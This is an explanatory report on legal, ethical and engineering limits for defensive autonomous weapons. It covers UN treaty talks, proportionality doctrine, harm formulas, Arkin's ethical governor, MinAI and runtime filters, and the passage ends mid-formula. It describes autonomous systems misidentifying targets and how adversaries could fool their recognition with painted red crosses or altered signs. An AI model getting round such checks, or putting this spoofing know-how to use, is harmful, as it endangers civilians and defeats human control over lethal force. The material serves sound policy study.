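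States also disagreed about whether the list was compulsory. Israel told the same United Nations session that the measures were practical tools which states might use where appropriate. Canada also did not see them as cumulative obligations. The ICRC had earlier said that every autonomous weapon needs all of the measures, even if the details vary. It had also pointed out that the measures set no maximum area or duration, and that some require only that the user be able to impose a limit. This second point seems to describe the text accurately. A rule that an interceptor must have some time limit would allow a limit of ten years, so its main effect would be to make someone choose a limit and take responsibility for it.

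An Irish proposal would have required people to keep the capacity to act on their judgement throughout a weapon's operation. Singapore objected that this was impossible in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds and nobody could usefully intervene. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that people be able to apply a fresh judgement to the weapon whenever the law calls for one. For a Phalanx, this might mean that the crew need not approve each burst but must be able to switch the gun off when friendly aircraft are due. Pakistan distinguished taking care from having the capacity to act. A commander can plan diligently and still have no means of restraining the weapon afterwards.

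According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026), the final text from the talks affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, and it restricts systems that cannot comply. But Russia, the United States and others insisted on changes, and the final version does not mention ethical considerations, predictability, reliability, explainability, traceability, or design and development.

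The last cut matters most for limits that engineers build in. The December draft said that states must take its prohibitions and measures into account in the design and development of weapons as well as in their use. Without that requirement, the measures apply mainly to commanders, who depend on what the manufacturer has provided. A commander can order a gun to stop after ten engagements, but if the software has no counter, a person has to keep count. The chair had also removed a paragraph on manufacture and related matters, which Austria and Brazil regretted. In another United Nations transcript, the chair explained that some delegations would not accept the treaty word "shall", and that the softer "should" might weaken duties that states already have.

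### Keeping people off the target list

When the final session began, the chair's text lacked two limits that the ICRC wanted. One was a ban on weapons that are triggered by a person's presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people. The other, which had appeared in earlier drafts, would restrict targets to objects that are military by nature.

The case for the first rule is that a weapon that targets people would have to recognise everyone the law protects, including wounded or surrendering soldiers as well as civilians. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking some of them. It also worries that police forces, armed groups and criminals might acquire these weapons.

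The second rule deals with objects whose status changes. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that an army borrows to carry soldiers and then returns. The bus is a military target while it carries the soldiers. An hour later it is full of commuters but looks the same to a camera. A warship's status does not change back like this, so a list that someone wrote in the morning is likely to still be correct in the afternoon. An envelope needs this stability because it consists entirely of decisions that people made earlier.

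A Phalanx or an Iron Dome battery that fires at missiles and rockets would pass both tests. Gould and Hamilton's guardian would fail the first test whenever it selected fighters on the ground, which is its most important use. The ICRC's rules therefore suit systems that defend places against munitions much better than systems that defend people against human attackers. Like the American exemption, they would let a weapon shoot down a crewed bomber.

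### Who opposes binding rules

Russia objects to new restrictions in general. At a preparatory meeting transcribed in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia said it saw no convincing argument for preventive limits or bans, that existing law already applies in full, and that autonomous weapons might reduce the harm war does to civilians. It accepted that humans must keep control but wanted each state to choose the method. Israel also considers existing law sufficient. The United States and Russia both prefer national guidelines to binding international rules, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*.

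The objection is partly valid for envelopes. A sensible perimeter for a gun on a ship in mid-ocean would be absurd for the same gun at an airport, and no treaty could list every case. But if each country sets its own rules, others may not know how those rules differ. This is a particular problem for defensive weapons, because limits that a neighbour hasn't seen are unlikely to reassure it.

According to Human Rights Watch, 76 states supported moving to negotiations by September 2026, including 70 of the convention's parties, a majority. The convention's members decide by consensus, so a majority was not enough. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that at the Review Conference in November some delegations refused to accept the word "negotiate" in the new mandate, and the others settled for "develop". The expert group's two-year mandate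 includes recommending whether the instrument should be binding. The UN Secretary-General had wanted a binding one finished by the end of 2026. News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) also reports that the ICRC regretted the outcome, which came a month after 163 states had backed a General Assembly committee's call to negotiate. For at least two more years, the limits on a defensive weapon will depend on its owner's rules and the general law of war.

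### Where an envelope fails

Singapore defended advance limits against demands for constant control, but it had acknowledged their weakness at an earlier United Nations session. It said that commanders can set mission parameters but cannot determine the weather or what an adversary does. Commanders therefore have to base the limits on the circumstances they expect.

Civilians may enter the area after the limits are set. Suppose a port authority closes a harbour from midnight to six, and a gun there has permission to fire at incoming missiles during those hours. The harbour is empty at midnight, so the person who set the limits has made no error. At three o'clock a fishing boat with a dead radio drifts in beneath the gun's line of fire. When a missile arrives, it still meets every condition for firing, because it is a permitted target inside the permitted area and hours. The gun fires, and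 the wreckage lands on the boat.

Norway raised a legal version of this problem in the United Nations debate. The law of war requires constant care to spare civilians, so a decision made before activation is not always enough, and people must reassess when circumstances change. Reassessing helps only if someone sees the boat and can reach the gun. Otherwise the time limit is the only protection left. If permission expires every hour and people check the harbour before each renewal, it rests on information at most an hour old. But each renewal also creates a risk that someone will be late and leave the harbour undefended.

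A friendly aircraft may match the profile. In a 1996 exercise in the Pacific, an American A-6 attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri to shoot at. The ship's Phalanx locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down, though both crew members ejected safely. Investigators found that the officer in charge had given the order to fire too early, while the aircraft was still within the gun's range. The gun measured speed and direction, which were similar for the target and the aircraft towing it. In the Iraq war of 2003, American Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, killing crew members.

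Narrowing the profile helps only up to a point, because many anti-ship missiles fly at about the speed of a fast jet. A minimum speed high enough to exclude jets would exclude those missiles too. Armed forces mostly deal with this through procedures outside the weapon, giving their pilots safe corridors and telling gun crews when aircraft are due back. These procedures can fail when a damaged aircraft returns early and takes the shortest route instead of the corridor.

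The attacker may also stay outside the envelope. A drone can fly below the minimum speed at which a gun will engage, and an enemy who watches the gun for long enough may work out roughly what that speed is. Rocket crews can stay outside even more easily. A crew 40 kilometres away can fire at a town all week, because a system that may engage only rockets in flight cannot attack the crew or its launcher. The defender uses an expensive interceptor on each cheap rocket until the interceptors run out.

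If the system could fire at the rocket launcher, limits on its target type, area and time would not settle how much harm to people living nearby the defence of the town could justify. Allowing this would take only a larger area and one more target type, and even the ICRC's second rule would permit it, because a rocket launcher is military by nature. But the system would then be firing into someone else's territory, at a truck that may have people living around it.

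## How much force counts as proportional in defence?

Suppose a rocket crew has parked its truck beside a row of houses, and any strike on the truck will probably kill some of the people in the houses. Whether the strike is proportional depends on which test is applied. Lawyers use the word for at least three, and an autonomous weapon can pass one while failing another.

### Three tests with one name

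The legal scholar Michael Schmitt's essay on the different meanings of proportionality, the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson*, explains how the concept limits defensive force between states. A state may use the kind and amount of force it needs to prevent an imminent attack or repel one under way, but it must choose the least harmful of its feasible options. The response need not be in kind, so a state under cyber attack may bomb the source if that works better and does less harm. It must use a cyber operation instead if that would stop the attack with less destruction. Civilian deaths matter to this test only when comparing the options.

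Collateral proportionality applies to each attack in an armed conflict. It requires weighing the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, which Schmitt stresses is not arithmetic. A strike that kills six fighters and seven civilians may be lawful. Killing the commander of a major unit could justify heavy civilian losses, while killing a few soldiers far from the front might justify none.

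Schmitt also sees no basis in current law for adding up civilian harm across separate attacks, so it matters what counts as one attack. Brehm (2017), in *Defending the Boundary*, describes two ways to count attacks by an autonomous weapon. If each selection of a target is a new attack, people must apply the proportionality test every time, which leaves little or no room for autonomy. If switching the weapon on begins a single attack, they must apply the test before they know how many times it will fire or at what targets.

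Human rights law, which covers police and border guards, sets the strictest test. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, force must be absolutely necessary and strictly proportionate to a legitimate aim, such as protecting someone from unlawful violence. Officers may use potentially lethal force only against a threat to life or, on some readings, a threat of serious injury. Unlike the law of war, this test gives full weight to harm to the attacker.

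A warship that shoots down a missile usually has to satisfy both defensive and collateral proportionality. Defensive proportionality is easy to satisfy, because destroying the missile is about the least that would stop it. If the ship is in an armed conflict, the crew must also consider where the wreckage will fall.

A gun on a peacetime border falls under human rights law. Brehm argues that such a gun cannot start a war by accident, because war requires a human decision, so the stricter test in human rights law still applies to its shots. Even in wartime, Brehm would apply that test wherever a state has enough control over the area to use force more selectively, for instance by arresting people.

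The former head of East Germany's border troops defended the mines along the border by pointing out that they lay in military zones, behind high fences and warning signs, and that people knew the danger. The European Court of Human Rights rejected similar arguments from other East German officials because the deaths did not result from force that was absolutely necessary for a lawful aim. A sentry gun that fires at everyone who crosses a line has the same defect. The maker of the Super aEgis II, a South Korean sentry gun, advertises that it can detect a person three kilometres away in daylight, but detecting someone does not show that they are a threat.

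A private guard robot would face similar limits under national law. In *Katko v. Briney*, a 1971 Iowa case that Roff cites, the owners of an empty farmhouse rigged a shotgun to fire when someone opened a bedroom door, and it badly wounded a man who had come to steal old bottles. The court held that nobody may use force likely to kill or seriously injure merely to protect property. A warehouse robot therefore could not shoot a thief, though it might be allowed to if the thief were about to kill a night watchman. Because the robot is itself property, it could not shoot to save itself either. Gould and Hamilton reached a similar conclusion about a single drone.

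One suggestion is to program machines that might face more than one legal test to follow human rights law at all times, on the grounds that it is stricter. Brehm objects that it is not always stricter. The law of war completely forbids direct attacks on certain people, while human rights law permits lethal force against anyone if it is absolutely necessary. Brehm also doubts that anyone could encode a whole body of law in a weapon.

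### Matching the attack or stopping it

Lawyers disagree about how to measure defensive proportionality. Kleczkowska describes two approaches. In the quantitative approach, lawyers compare the response with the attack in casualties, damage and weapons. In the functional approach, they ask whether the response goes further than its defensive aim requires. Schmitt takes the functional view and considers it a common mistake to require that the response be equivalent to the attack.

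The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose a crew fires one rocket a day at a town, and the rockets have damaged three roofs but hurt nobody. The town has run out of interceptors, and the only way left to stop the crew is to hit its launcher in an otherwise empty field, which would kill six soldiers. The strike is disproportionate on the quantitative approach, because six deaths outweigh three damaged roofs, but proportionate on the functional approach, because nothing milder would stop the rockets.

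Suppose the crew fires one salvo that kills forty soldiers, and its government then calls off the attack and withdraws. Under the quantitative approach, a response that killed about forty people could count as proportional, although the requirement of necessity should still forbid it. The functional approach allows no force, because there is no longer an attack to stop.

The best-known judgment fits either approach. In April 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the American warship USS Samuel B. Roberts hit a mine in the Persian Gulf. The explosion injured ten sailors and badly damaged the ship but killed nobody. Four days later, American forces attacked two Iranian oil platform complexes as part of an operation that also destroyed two Iranian frigates and several other vessels and aircraft. Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's court for disputes between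 states. In its *Oil Platforms* judgment, the ICJ (2003) held that neither the whole operation nor the attack on the platforms was a proportionate response to the mining of one ship that did not sink.

The functional approach would probably have led to the same result as the seemingly quantitative comparison of one damaged ship with a much larger operation, since wrecking an oil platform does little to stop a mine. The court was not satisfied that attacking the platforms was necessary, noting that the United States had repeatedly complained to Iran about mines but apparently never about military activity on the platforms.

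Other parts of the judgment matter more for a machine. The court refused to judge the platform attack in isolation from the rest of the operation, so software that checked each engagement separately could approve every one even if the total force was disproportionate. The court also found the evidence that Iran had laid the mine "highly suggestive, but not conclusive", and a system that retaliated seconds after an explosion would have much less evidence than the court had.

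Kleczkowska adopts a compromise from the lawyer Tom Ruys. The response should be reasonably proportionate in scale and nature to the attack, and a state that goes further must justify this by the specific aim of its defence. A designer could apply this by letting the system respond by itself up to roughly the scale of the attack and requiring it to ask a person before doing more. In the case of the three roofs, a commander would then have to decide whether to kill the six soldiers, and would probably have time to decide because the next rocket is a day away.

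The functional approach also has a gap, because it sets no upper limit on force. In *Proportionate Defense*, the philosopher McMahan distinguishes necessity from proportionality, which lawyers often treat as one. Necessity compares a defensive act with other ways of preventing the same harm, whereas proportionality compares it with doing nothing to prevent the harm. If killing someone is the only way to stop them from pinching you viciously, killing them is necessary but disproportionate, so you have to accept the pinch.

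By this standard, the functional approach is largely a necessity test. A machine that applied it alone would kill the pincher. A designer therefore needs separate checks for whether a milder option would work and whether stopping the attack is worth the harm. Sometimes the second check should lead the machine to let the attack succeed.

### Harm to attackers and harm to bystanders

McMahan also distinguishes two kinds of proportionality by who suffers the harm. People who are liable to defensive harm have lost their right not to suffer it, usually because they are responsible for an unjustified threat. Narrow proportionality limits how much harm a defender may do to them. Wide proportionality limits harm to people who are not liable, such as the families living beside the rocket launcher.

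A defender may proportionately inflict much more harm on an attacker than on a bystander. A defender may kill a torturer if nothing else will stop the torture, even though death is a greater harm than the torture. Killing a bystander to spare someone else a lesser harm is almost never permissible. Killing a bystander can be justified only if it prevents a substantially greater harm, and McMahan does not quantify how much greater.

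An attacker's liability also has limits. Suppose a frightened conscript is loading the rockets and bears so little responsibility that he is liable only to a minor injury, but nothing short of killing him will stop a launch that would kill fifty people. McMahan would justify the minor injury by the conscript's liability and the rest of the harm as the lesser evil. He is unsure whether imposing that extra harm on a partly liable conscript is any better than imposing it on a bystander. Anyone designing software to compare those two options would have to decide whether it is.

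The law's test of collateral proportionality is a form of wide proportionality, since it counts only harm to civilians. McMahan knows of no rule in the law of war that forbids killing more enemy soldiers than the advantage gained would justify, but he thinks there must be a moral limit. In the Falklands War, Britain killed about 650 Argentine soldiers to keep islands with 1,800 inhabitants, and McMahan thinks that killing another 100,000 would have been disproportionate. He doubts that the law should adopt such a limit, partly because states would ignore it and partly because it could discourage victims of aggression from fighting back. The designers of a defensive machine could still adopt one voluntarily.

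Software that follows McMahan's view has to count harm to attackers separately from harm to bystanders. If it only minimised total deaths, it would not shoot two gunmen to save one victim. If it ignored attackers' deaths, it might kill a whole platoon to protect an empty patrol vehicle. Even with separate totals, the software would have to decide which total each person belongs in, and a camera can show that someone is carrying a rocket but not whether they were forced to.

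### Can autonomous weapons make a just defence disproportionate?

Roff's objection to fighting a defensive war with autonomous weapons would still apply even if a machine made all these judgements perfectly. Her example is a government that would send only machines.

Roff begins by noting that if only machines face the invader, the immediate threat is to property, which does not normally justify killing. The obvious reply is that the machines are protecting a country, whose territory and independence are still at stake. Roff then argues that the government must look beyond the first round of fighting, because the machines may fail and people may have to take over. She writes the proportionality of the war as a sum over successive times:

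P = Σ [b(Tᵢ) − h(Tᵢ)], where the war is proportionate only if P ≥ 0.

Here b is the benefit at each time and h is the harm. The total includes every foreseeable harm but only the benefits connected with the just cause. Suppose the machines produce a benefit of 100 and a harm of 20 in the first round, for a total of 80. If the way they fought makes the second round so bitter that it brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 110, the total falls to −20, and the war is disproportionate.

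Roff expects the second round of fighting to go badly because an enemy that faces machines will conclude that its soldiers are not considered worth risking a human life to fight. She cites evidence that American drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia created hostility and helped armed groups recruit, and that wars between parties who hate each other are harder to settle by negotiation. She also expects an arms race. She concludes that a threatened state must be willing to risk its own people first, which she admits is counterintuitive.

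Phillips (2021), in *The Automation of Authority*, replies that any imbalance in numbers, position or technology causes resentment, and that a state with a just cause need not worry so much about what its enemy thinks. On the arms race, Phillips points out that war must still be a last resort, however cheap it becomes, and expects that oversight in the large democracies able to build these weapons will prevent most abuses.

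The point about imbalance is good, but Roff's argument does not depend on whether the resentment is fair, because more people die either way if it prolongs the war. The faith in democracies looks weaker, since Kleczkowska's list of autonomous air defences already includes Russian and Chinese systems. Still, Roff calls her arguments conjectural, and her main evidence comes from strikes on people in their own countries. Soldiers might feel less wronged if a machine shoots them while they are invading another country.

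A more common objection is that machines cannot judge proportionality. Kleczkowska doubts that an autonomous weapon could balance values such as human life and the security of a state. Martin (2025) says in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality* that collateral proportionality requires complex, contextual judgement, and uses it to examine whether the law of war needs changing. But computer scientists have defined one part of the judgement, the harm an action does, precisely enough to calculate it.

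### Harm compared with what?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual Harm*, measure harm against a baseline, which in their definition is what would have happened under some default action. If U is how well things go for a person, the harm is

h = max(0, U under the default − U under the action).

Gains count as zero, so a benefit to one person cannot cancel harm to another. When outcomes depend on chance, the definition averages over what might have happened under the default, given what did happen.

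A medical example shows why this differs from counting survivors. Suppose half of all patients with a disease recover without treatment. A mild drug cures 60 percent of patients and does nothing for the rest, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 percent survive. A strong drug cures 80 percent and kills the other 20 percent through an allergic reaction. Both drugs have the same survival rate, but half of the people the strong drug kills would have lived without it, so it harms 10 percent of patients, while the mild drug harms nobody.

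We can apply the definition to an interceptor. A rocket is heading for a street, where it will kill four people. If the system intercepts it early, all four survive, but the wreckage kills a farmer. If the system waits until the rocket has passed the farm, the interception is less effective and two of the four die.

| | Do nothing | Intercept early | Intercept late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total deaths | 4 | 1 | 2 |
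| Harm, if the baseline is doing nothing | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Harm, if the baseline is early interception | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Harm, if the baseline is no rocket at all | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The facts are the same in every row, but the least harmful choice depends on the baseline. If the baseline is doing nothing, late interception harms nobody, because the two people who die would have died anyway. If the system normally intercepts early and the town relies on this, early interception is a natural baseline, and waiting harms two people. If the baseline is that no rocket was fired, the attacker's victims are counted as harmed by the system, along with its own victims.

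Richens and his co-authors propose that a machine consider more than harm by maximising U − λh, where h is harm and λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. If U is minus the number of deaths and the baseline is doing nothing, early interception scores −1 − λ, late interception scores −2, and doing nothing scores −4. The machine intercepts early if λ is below 1 and late if λ is above 1. A λ above 1 fits the common view that killing someone is worse than failing to save them, but here it leads to one more death.

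*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) defines harm relative to a default level of well-being instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when an alternative would have left them better off. If the default is staying alive, early interception harms the farmer and late interception harms the two people in the street. The default also determines when failing to help someone counts as harming them.

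Their definition uses a formal theory of causation, which handles a case that simple comparison gets wrong. Suppose wreckage from two interceptors hits the farmhouse at the same moment, and either piece alone would have killed the farmer. Taking away one interceptor would not have saved him, so by simple comparison neither harmed him. The formal theory avoids this result because both interceptors count as causes under it.

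Philosophers have had similar trouble choosing a baseline. McMahan argues against comparing a war with whatever the state would otherwise have done, because a state that would otherwise have committed genocide could then justify almost any war. The same problem could arise in software. If its default response to rockets were to shell the whole district, a strike that killed ten families there would count as harmless. McMahan instead counts only the relevant good and bad effects that the defensive act causes, and ignores what the defender might otherwise have done. On this view, firing an interceptor would not be disproportionate just because it left none for the next town, though it might still be wrong.

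### What a machine can estimate

In a judgment on military occupation that Schmitt discusses, Israel's Supreme Court divides proportionality into three parts. A measure must be rationally connected to its goal, be the least harmful one that would achieve it, and do damage that is in proper proportion to its benefit.

A machine could help most in judging whether force would serve its goal and whether milder means would work. It could estimate where a rocket will land, how likely an interception is to succeed, where wreckage will fall, and whether jamming would stop a drone. These estimates may be badly wrong, but engineers can test many of them in trials. Estimates of what would have happened without an interception are harder to check, because nobody sees where an intercepted rocket would have landed. Engineers can still compare the system's predictions with where the rockets it lets through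 land. People also have to supply a baseline for measuring harm and a way to compare different people's injuries before the machine can find the least harmful option.

Weighing damage against benefit depends much more on values. Two people could agree on how many people would die in each case of the interceptor example and still disagree about whether to fire early. More data would not settle how much extra weight to give to killing someone, whether attackers' deaths should count, or how many civilian deaths destroying a launcher would justify. Assessing military advantage requires both predictions and value judgements. A computer might predict that destroying the launcher would prevent twenty rockets from being fired, but someone must decide how much weight to give that benefit.

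The Israeli court also recognised that several measures may all be proportionate. This makes the designer's task easier, because the values need only fall within a defensible range. But a program has to use particular values, whether in a formula or in a table like the one for acceptable damage in Arkin's ethical governor. If λ is 0.9, the interceptor fires early and the farmer dies, whereas if λ is 1.1, it waits and two people in the street die.

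## How have limits on force been written as code?

The best-known attempt to write limits on force into software is the ethical governor, which Ronald Arkin, Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan built at the Georgia Institute of Technology in 2009. At runtime, an armed robot's ordinary control software proposes an action, such as bombing a convoy, and the governor approves, changes or blocks it. When it blocks an attack, it reports the rule responsible to the planning software and the operator. The name comes from the mechanical governor that keeps a steam engine within safe limits.

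The prototype ran only in simulation, on a drone that attacked ground targets. A defensive machine could still use most of the prototype's parts, but would have most of the same problems.

### How the governor decides

The governor stores each rule, or constraint, as a record with seven fields. One gives the rule's type, either a prohibition on lethal force or an obligation to use it. Five others give its origin, whether it is switched on, a short description, a full description, and a class, such as discrimination or proportionality, that the program uses to sort the rules. The last field holds the logical form, the part the program evaluates. For the ban on attacking cultural property, this is "target discriminated AND target within proximity of cultural landmark", where "discriminated" means that the software has identified the target. The ban applies if both parts are true.

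A long-term store holds rules from the law of war, and changing them requires two-key permission. A short-term store holds the rules of engagement, a commander's orders about when to use force on a particular mission.

The recognition software gives each object a class, such as combatant, and a degree of certainty. People set a minimum certainty for each class before the mission. If the minimum for combatants is 95 percent and the software's certainty is 90 percent, the drone is not allowed to attack, though it could fly closer for a better view. The governor then checks four conditions and blocks the attack if any of them is not met.

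1. Is the identification certain enough?
2. Are all the prohibitions silent?
3. Does at least one obligation apply?
4. Can some weapon destroy the target with an acceptable amount of harm?

Because prohibitions come before obligations, an order to attack can never override a prohibition. The third question is less usual because it requires an explicit obligation before the drone may fire, even when nothing forbids firing. Arkin, Wagner and Duncan argue in *Responsibility and Lethality for Unmanned Systems* that this makes it clearer who is responsible for an attack. Before each mission, the operator has to read every obligation and tick a box to accept it. Only a person may override a prohibition. Like Gould and Hamilton's machine, the robot has no right to defend itself but may defend others, such as soldiers under attack.

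For the fourth question, the program starts with the most effective weapon and tries every release point from which that weapon would destroy the target. It discards points that would break a prohibition, estimates the deaths and damage from each remaining point, and keeps the one that would do the least harm. It then looks up whether that much harm is acceptable.

| Military necessity | No collateral damage | Low | Medium | High |
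|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 2 | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| 3 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 4 | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Forbidden |
| 5 (highest) | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted | Permitted |

If the harm is too high, the program moves to the next most effective weapon and searches again. If no weapons are left to try, it does not allow the system to attack.

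"Military necessity" here means how important it is to destroy the target, not whether milder means would work. The designers invented the values for the demonstration. Levels 3 and 4 are identical. Level 5 permits even the highest category of harm, so it would matter greatly who could rate a target 5.

### The cemetery and the convoy

For both published tests, the designers set the control software to attack every enemy it identified, so that only the governor could stop it.

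In one test, the drone finds a group of enemy soldiers at a funeral, in a cemetery inside the zone where it may attack. The control software proposes an attack. The governor's data list the target as inside the zone, identified by the software, and close to a cultural landmark. The ban on attacking cultural property therefore applies, so the governor blocks the attack and reports why.

In the other test, an enemy convoy has stopped with a hospital to its west, a crowded apartment building to its north and a parked taxi to its south. No prohibition applies to the convoy, and one of the mission's obligations is to attack enemy convoys, so the governor starts its search. It rejects release points from which a 500-pound bomb would damage the hospital, because the law forbids that, or the apartment building, because the harm would be too great for a target of this importance. It then finds a point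 that spares both buildings but may kill whoever is in the taxi, and approves the attack.

The taxi example shows a flaw in the program's search, which stops at the first weapon with acceptable harm. In the designers' invented figures, the bomb had a 90 percent chance of destroying a small convoy and could hurt civilians within 2,000 feet. A Hellfire missile had a 20 percent chance but could hurt civilians only within 20 feet, so it might have spared the taxi. The drone carried four Hellfires, and firing all of them would have succeeded about 59 percent of the time if each had an independent 20 percent chance. A commander might still prefer the bomb, but the program never compared the two options. It minimizes harm only for the most effective acceptable weapon, so it can miss a less harmful option that uses a different one.

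The tests show that the rules give the intended answer when the facts are right. But the simulation supplied the facts, and the designers explicitly assumed that the system would recognize targets accurately. A real camera over the cemetery would have shown only some people standing around a grave. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) identifies drawing the right distinctions as the governor's main difficulty, since the machine must do this before it can apply any rule, and even people find it very hard when fighters don't wear uniforms.

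In a later paper, *Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, Arkin, Wagner and colleagues propose simulating many variants of the convoy mission and scoring the weapon, where 0 means that the proposed use is illegal and 1 means that it barely meets the law. The score would help someone decide whether to deploy a weapon, but it would not stop a particular shot.

### A governor for a town

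Suppose a drone carrying a bomb is flying over a row of houses towards a crowded square. The town's defensive autonomous system can jam the drone's radio link or shoot it down. We can keep the governor's four questions and replace the obligation to attack convoys with an obligation to stop attacks on people in the town.

Say that the drone will kill ten people if it gets through. Jamming stops it 70 percent of the time and causes 0.1 deaths on average, because a jammed drone sometimes crashes into a house. Shooting stops it 95 percent of the time, but wreckage and stray rounds kill one person on average. The expected deaths are then:

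- doing nothing: 10
- jamming: 0.3 × 10 + 0.1 = 3.1
- shooting: 0.05 × 10 + 1 = 1.5

The original search would try the gun first, because it is more effective. If the table accepted one expected death, the system would fire without considering the jammer. To keep the system defensive, a designer might instead have it try the mildest means first and stop at the first one likely enough to work. The choice would then depend on the chance of success required. The system would jam if the threshold were 60 percent and shoot if it were 80 percent.

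A third program could choose the option with the fewest expected deaths. With the figures above, it shoots, but changing any one of several inputs reverses the choice.

| Change to one input | Jamming | Shooting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.1 | 1.5 | Shoot |
| Jamming works 90 percent of the time | 1.1 | 1.5 | Jam |
| Wreckage and stray rounds kill three people on average | 3.1 | 3.5 | Jam |
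| The drone would kill three people | 1.0 | 1.15 | Jam |
| The chance that the drone is attacking is only 30 percent | 1.0 | 1.15 | Jam |
| Each death the system causes counts as three | 3.3 | 3.5 | Jam |

Jamming would fail completely against a drone that flies without a radio link. The weight in the last row is a value judgment, like λ in the harm formula.

If the system has time to jam first and then shoot if jamming fails, expected deaths fall to 0.1 + 0.3 × 1.5 = 0.55. Detecting the drone ten seconds earlier might therefore save more lives than a better rule for choosing between jamming and shooting.

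The example also shows that each means of defence needs its own certainty threshold, which should be higher when a mistake would do more harm. With a single threshold of 90 percent, a system that estimated a 30 percent chance of attack would do nothing, and three people would die on average. With the original figures, jamming saves lives on balance once the chance of an attack exceeds about 1.4 percent, but shooting is better than jamming only above 36 percent.

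### Coding only the clear prohibitions

These estimates demand a lot of a weapon's computer, and Galliott and Scholz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence in Weapons*, think the governor attempts too much. They propose MinAI, a weapon with only a short list of things it must not attack, including protected symbols such as the red cross, protected sites such as hospitals, and people who are surrendering. A person chooses the target, and the weapon aborts the strike if its sensors then unexpectedly find something on the list there. It never has to work out whether an attack is proportionate. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021) repeats the proposal and calls a machine that could make the full judgement a remote prospect.

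The weapon is guaranteed not to attack anything it recognises as being on the list, but an enemy can interfere with that recognition. The simplest trick is to paint a red cross on an ammunition store. Galliott and Scholz reply that this breaks the law of war, and that armed forces can check suspicious symbols with the Red Cross. The weapon reacts only to a symbol that the people choosing the target did not know about, so those people can still attack the store once they have exposed the fake.

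Another trick is to alter a real symbol so that software misreads it. Galliott and Scholz describe an experiment in which an image classifier mistook altered stop signs for speed-limit signs every time. Other researchers then tested a system that first finds the sign in the whole scene, as a real vehicle must, and it read the signs correctly every time. Galliott and Scholz accept that this needs more research.

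The MinAI proposal suits attacking weapons better than defensive ones. Aborting a bomb strike usually makes the people near the target safer, but aborting an interception lets the missile land. An attacker could exploit this by painting a red cross on the missile, so an interceptor's list of prohibitions should cover what is near or below the missile and ignore any markings on it. MinAI also relies on a person to judge whatever the list doesn't cover, and an autonomous defensive system has nobody doing that for each target. A list of clear prohibitions is still useful for such a system, but it needs other limits too.

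### Orders and decision rules that a computer can check

A longer set of rules is less worrying if someone can prove how the machine will apply it. *Doctrine and Ethics Compliant Autonomy Using An Ontological Framework* (Brutzman, Blais and colleagues, 2022) describes a way to write mission orders that both officers and computers can read. The work comes largely from the US Naval Postgraduate School and grew out of sea trials with underwater robots.

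A mission in this form is a diagram of goals joined by arrows. A goal can end in success, in final failure, or because the robot detects that continuing would break a constraint, and each ending can lead to a different next step. For example, a robot boat guarding a harbour may have the goal of escorting a stranger's boat out. If it succeeds, it goes back on patrol. If its engine fails for good, it calls for a tow. If the other boat heads into an area full of swimmers, following would break a safety rule, so the robot boat stops and asks its commander for orders. If the design treated the last two endings as the same, the robot boat might call for a tow when it should ask for orders.

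Software translates the diagram into formal logic, and a program then checks every path through the diagram. The program can prove that the vehicles are capable of achieving the goals, that no path breaks a constraint, and that at least one path might complete the mission. Without the last proof, a plan that kept the boat at the dock could pass because it would break no constraint.

The guarantee covers only the diagram. Its proof assumes, based on a statement in the mission file, that the boat can tell when it is about to breach any of its constraints. If the boat's camera can't detect swimmers at dusk, the boat will follow the stranger in among them, even though the proof is still valid. Brutzman and colleagues also leave it to the people who write the orders to settle conflicts between priorities in advance. Any loop in the diagram needs a time limit to ensure that the mission ends.

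A related technique, model checking, can test the decision rules themselves. Engineers write a mathematical model of the program and its surroundings, and a checker examines every state the model can reach. A governor with 20 yes-or-no inputs has about a million combinations, too many for a person to check but easy for a computer. This is useful partly because small errors can have large effects. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes a robot whose designers gave each kind of harm a numerical penalty, and warns that a single typing error could reverse the robot's priorities.

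Nallur also describes how Dennis and others used model checking in 2016 to verify that an autonomous aircraft's planner would always choose a plan that broke as few of its ethical rules as possible. Nallur objects that this approach assumes designers have foreseen the situation, and doubts that it would work in open, changing surroundings. For a town's gun, a checker could prove that the program never fires while the input "airspace closed" is false, but not that the input is correct when an air ambulance takes off without telling anyone.

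Better sensors would not remove every limit on a program's judgement. *Logical Limitations to Machine Ethics with Consequences to Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2014) imagines drones that inspect the software driving a convoy and must use deadly force if, and only if, that software is malicious. Even when the drones have all the relevant information, a result from the theory of computation rules out any program that always finds the right answer. This prevents perfect judgement but matters less for safety, because a designer can let the program answer "don't know" and require a person to decide in those cases. Such a program will sometimes fail to stop a malicious convoy, but it need not attack an innocent one.

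### Filters that change as little as possible

Control engineers, who design software that steers machines, have runtime filters with stronger guarantees about movement. Suppose a guard drone must never fly into an airliner's corridor. Let h be the drone's distance from the corridor, so that h is positive while the drone is outside and zero at the edge. The filter allows only those movements u for which

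ḣ(u) + α(h) ≥ 0,

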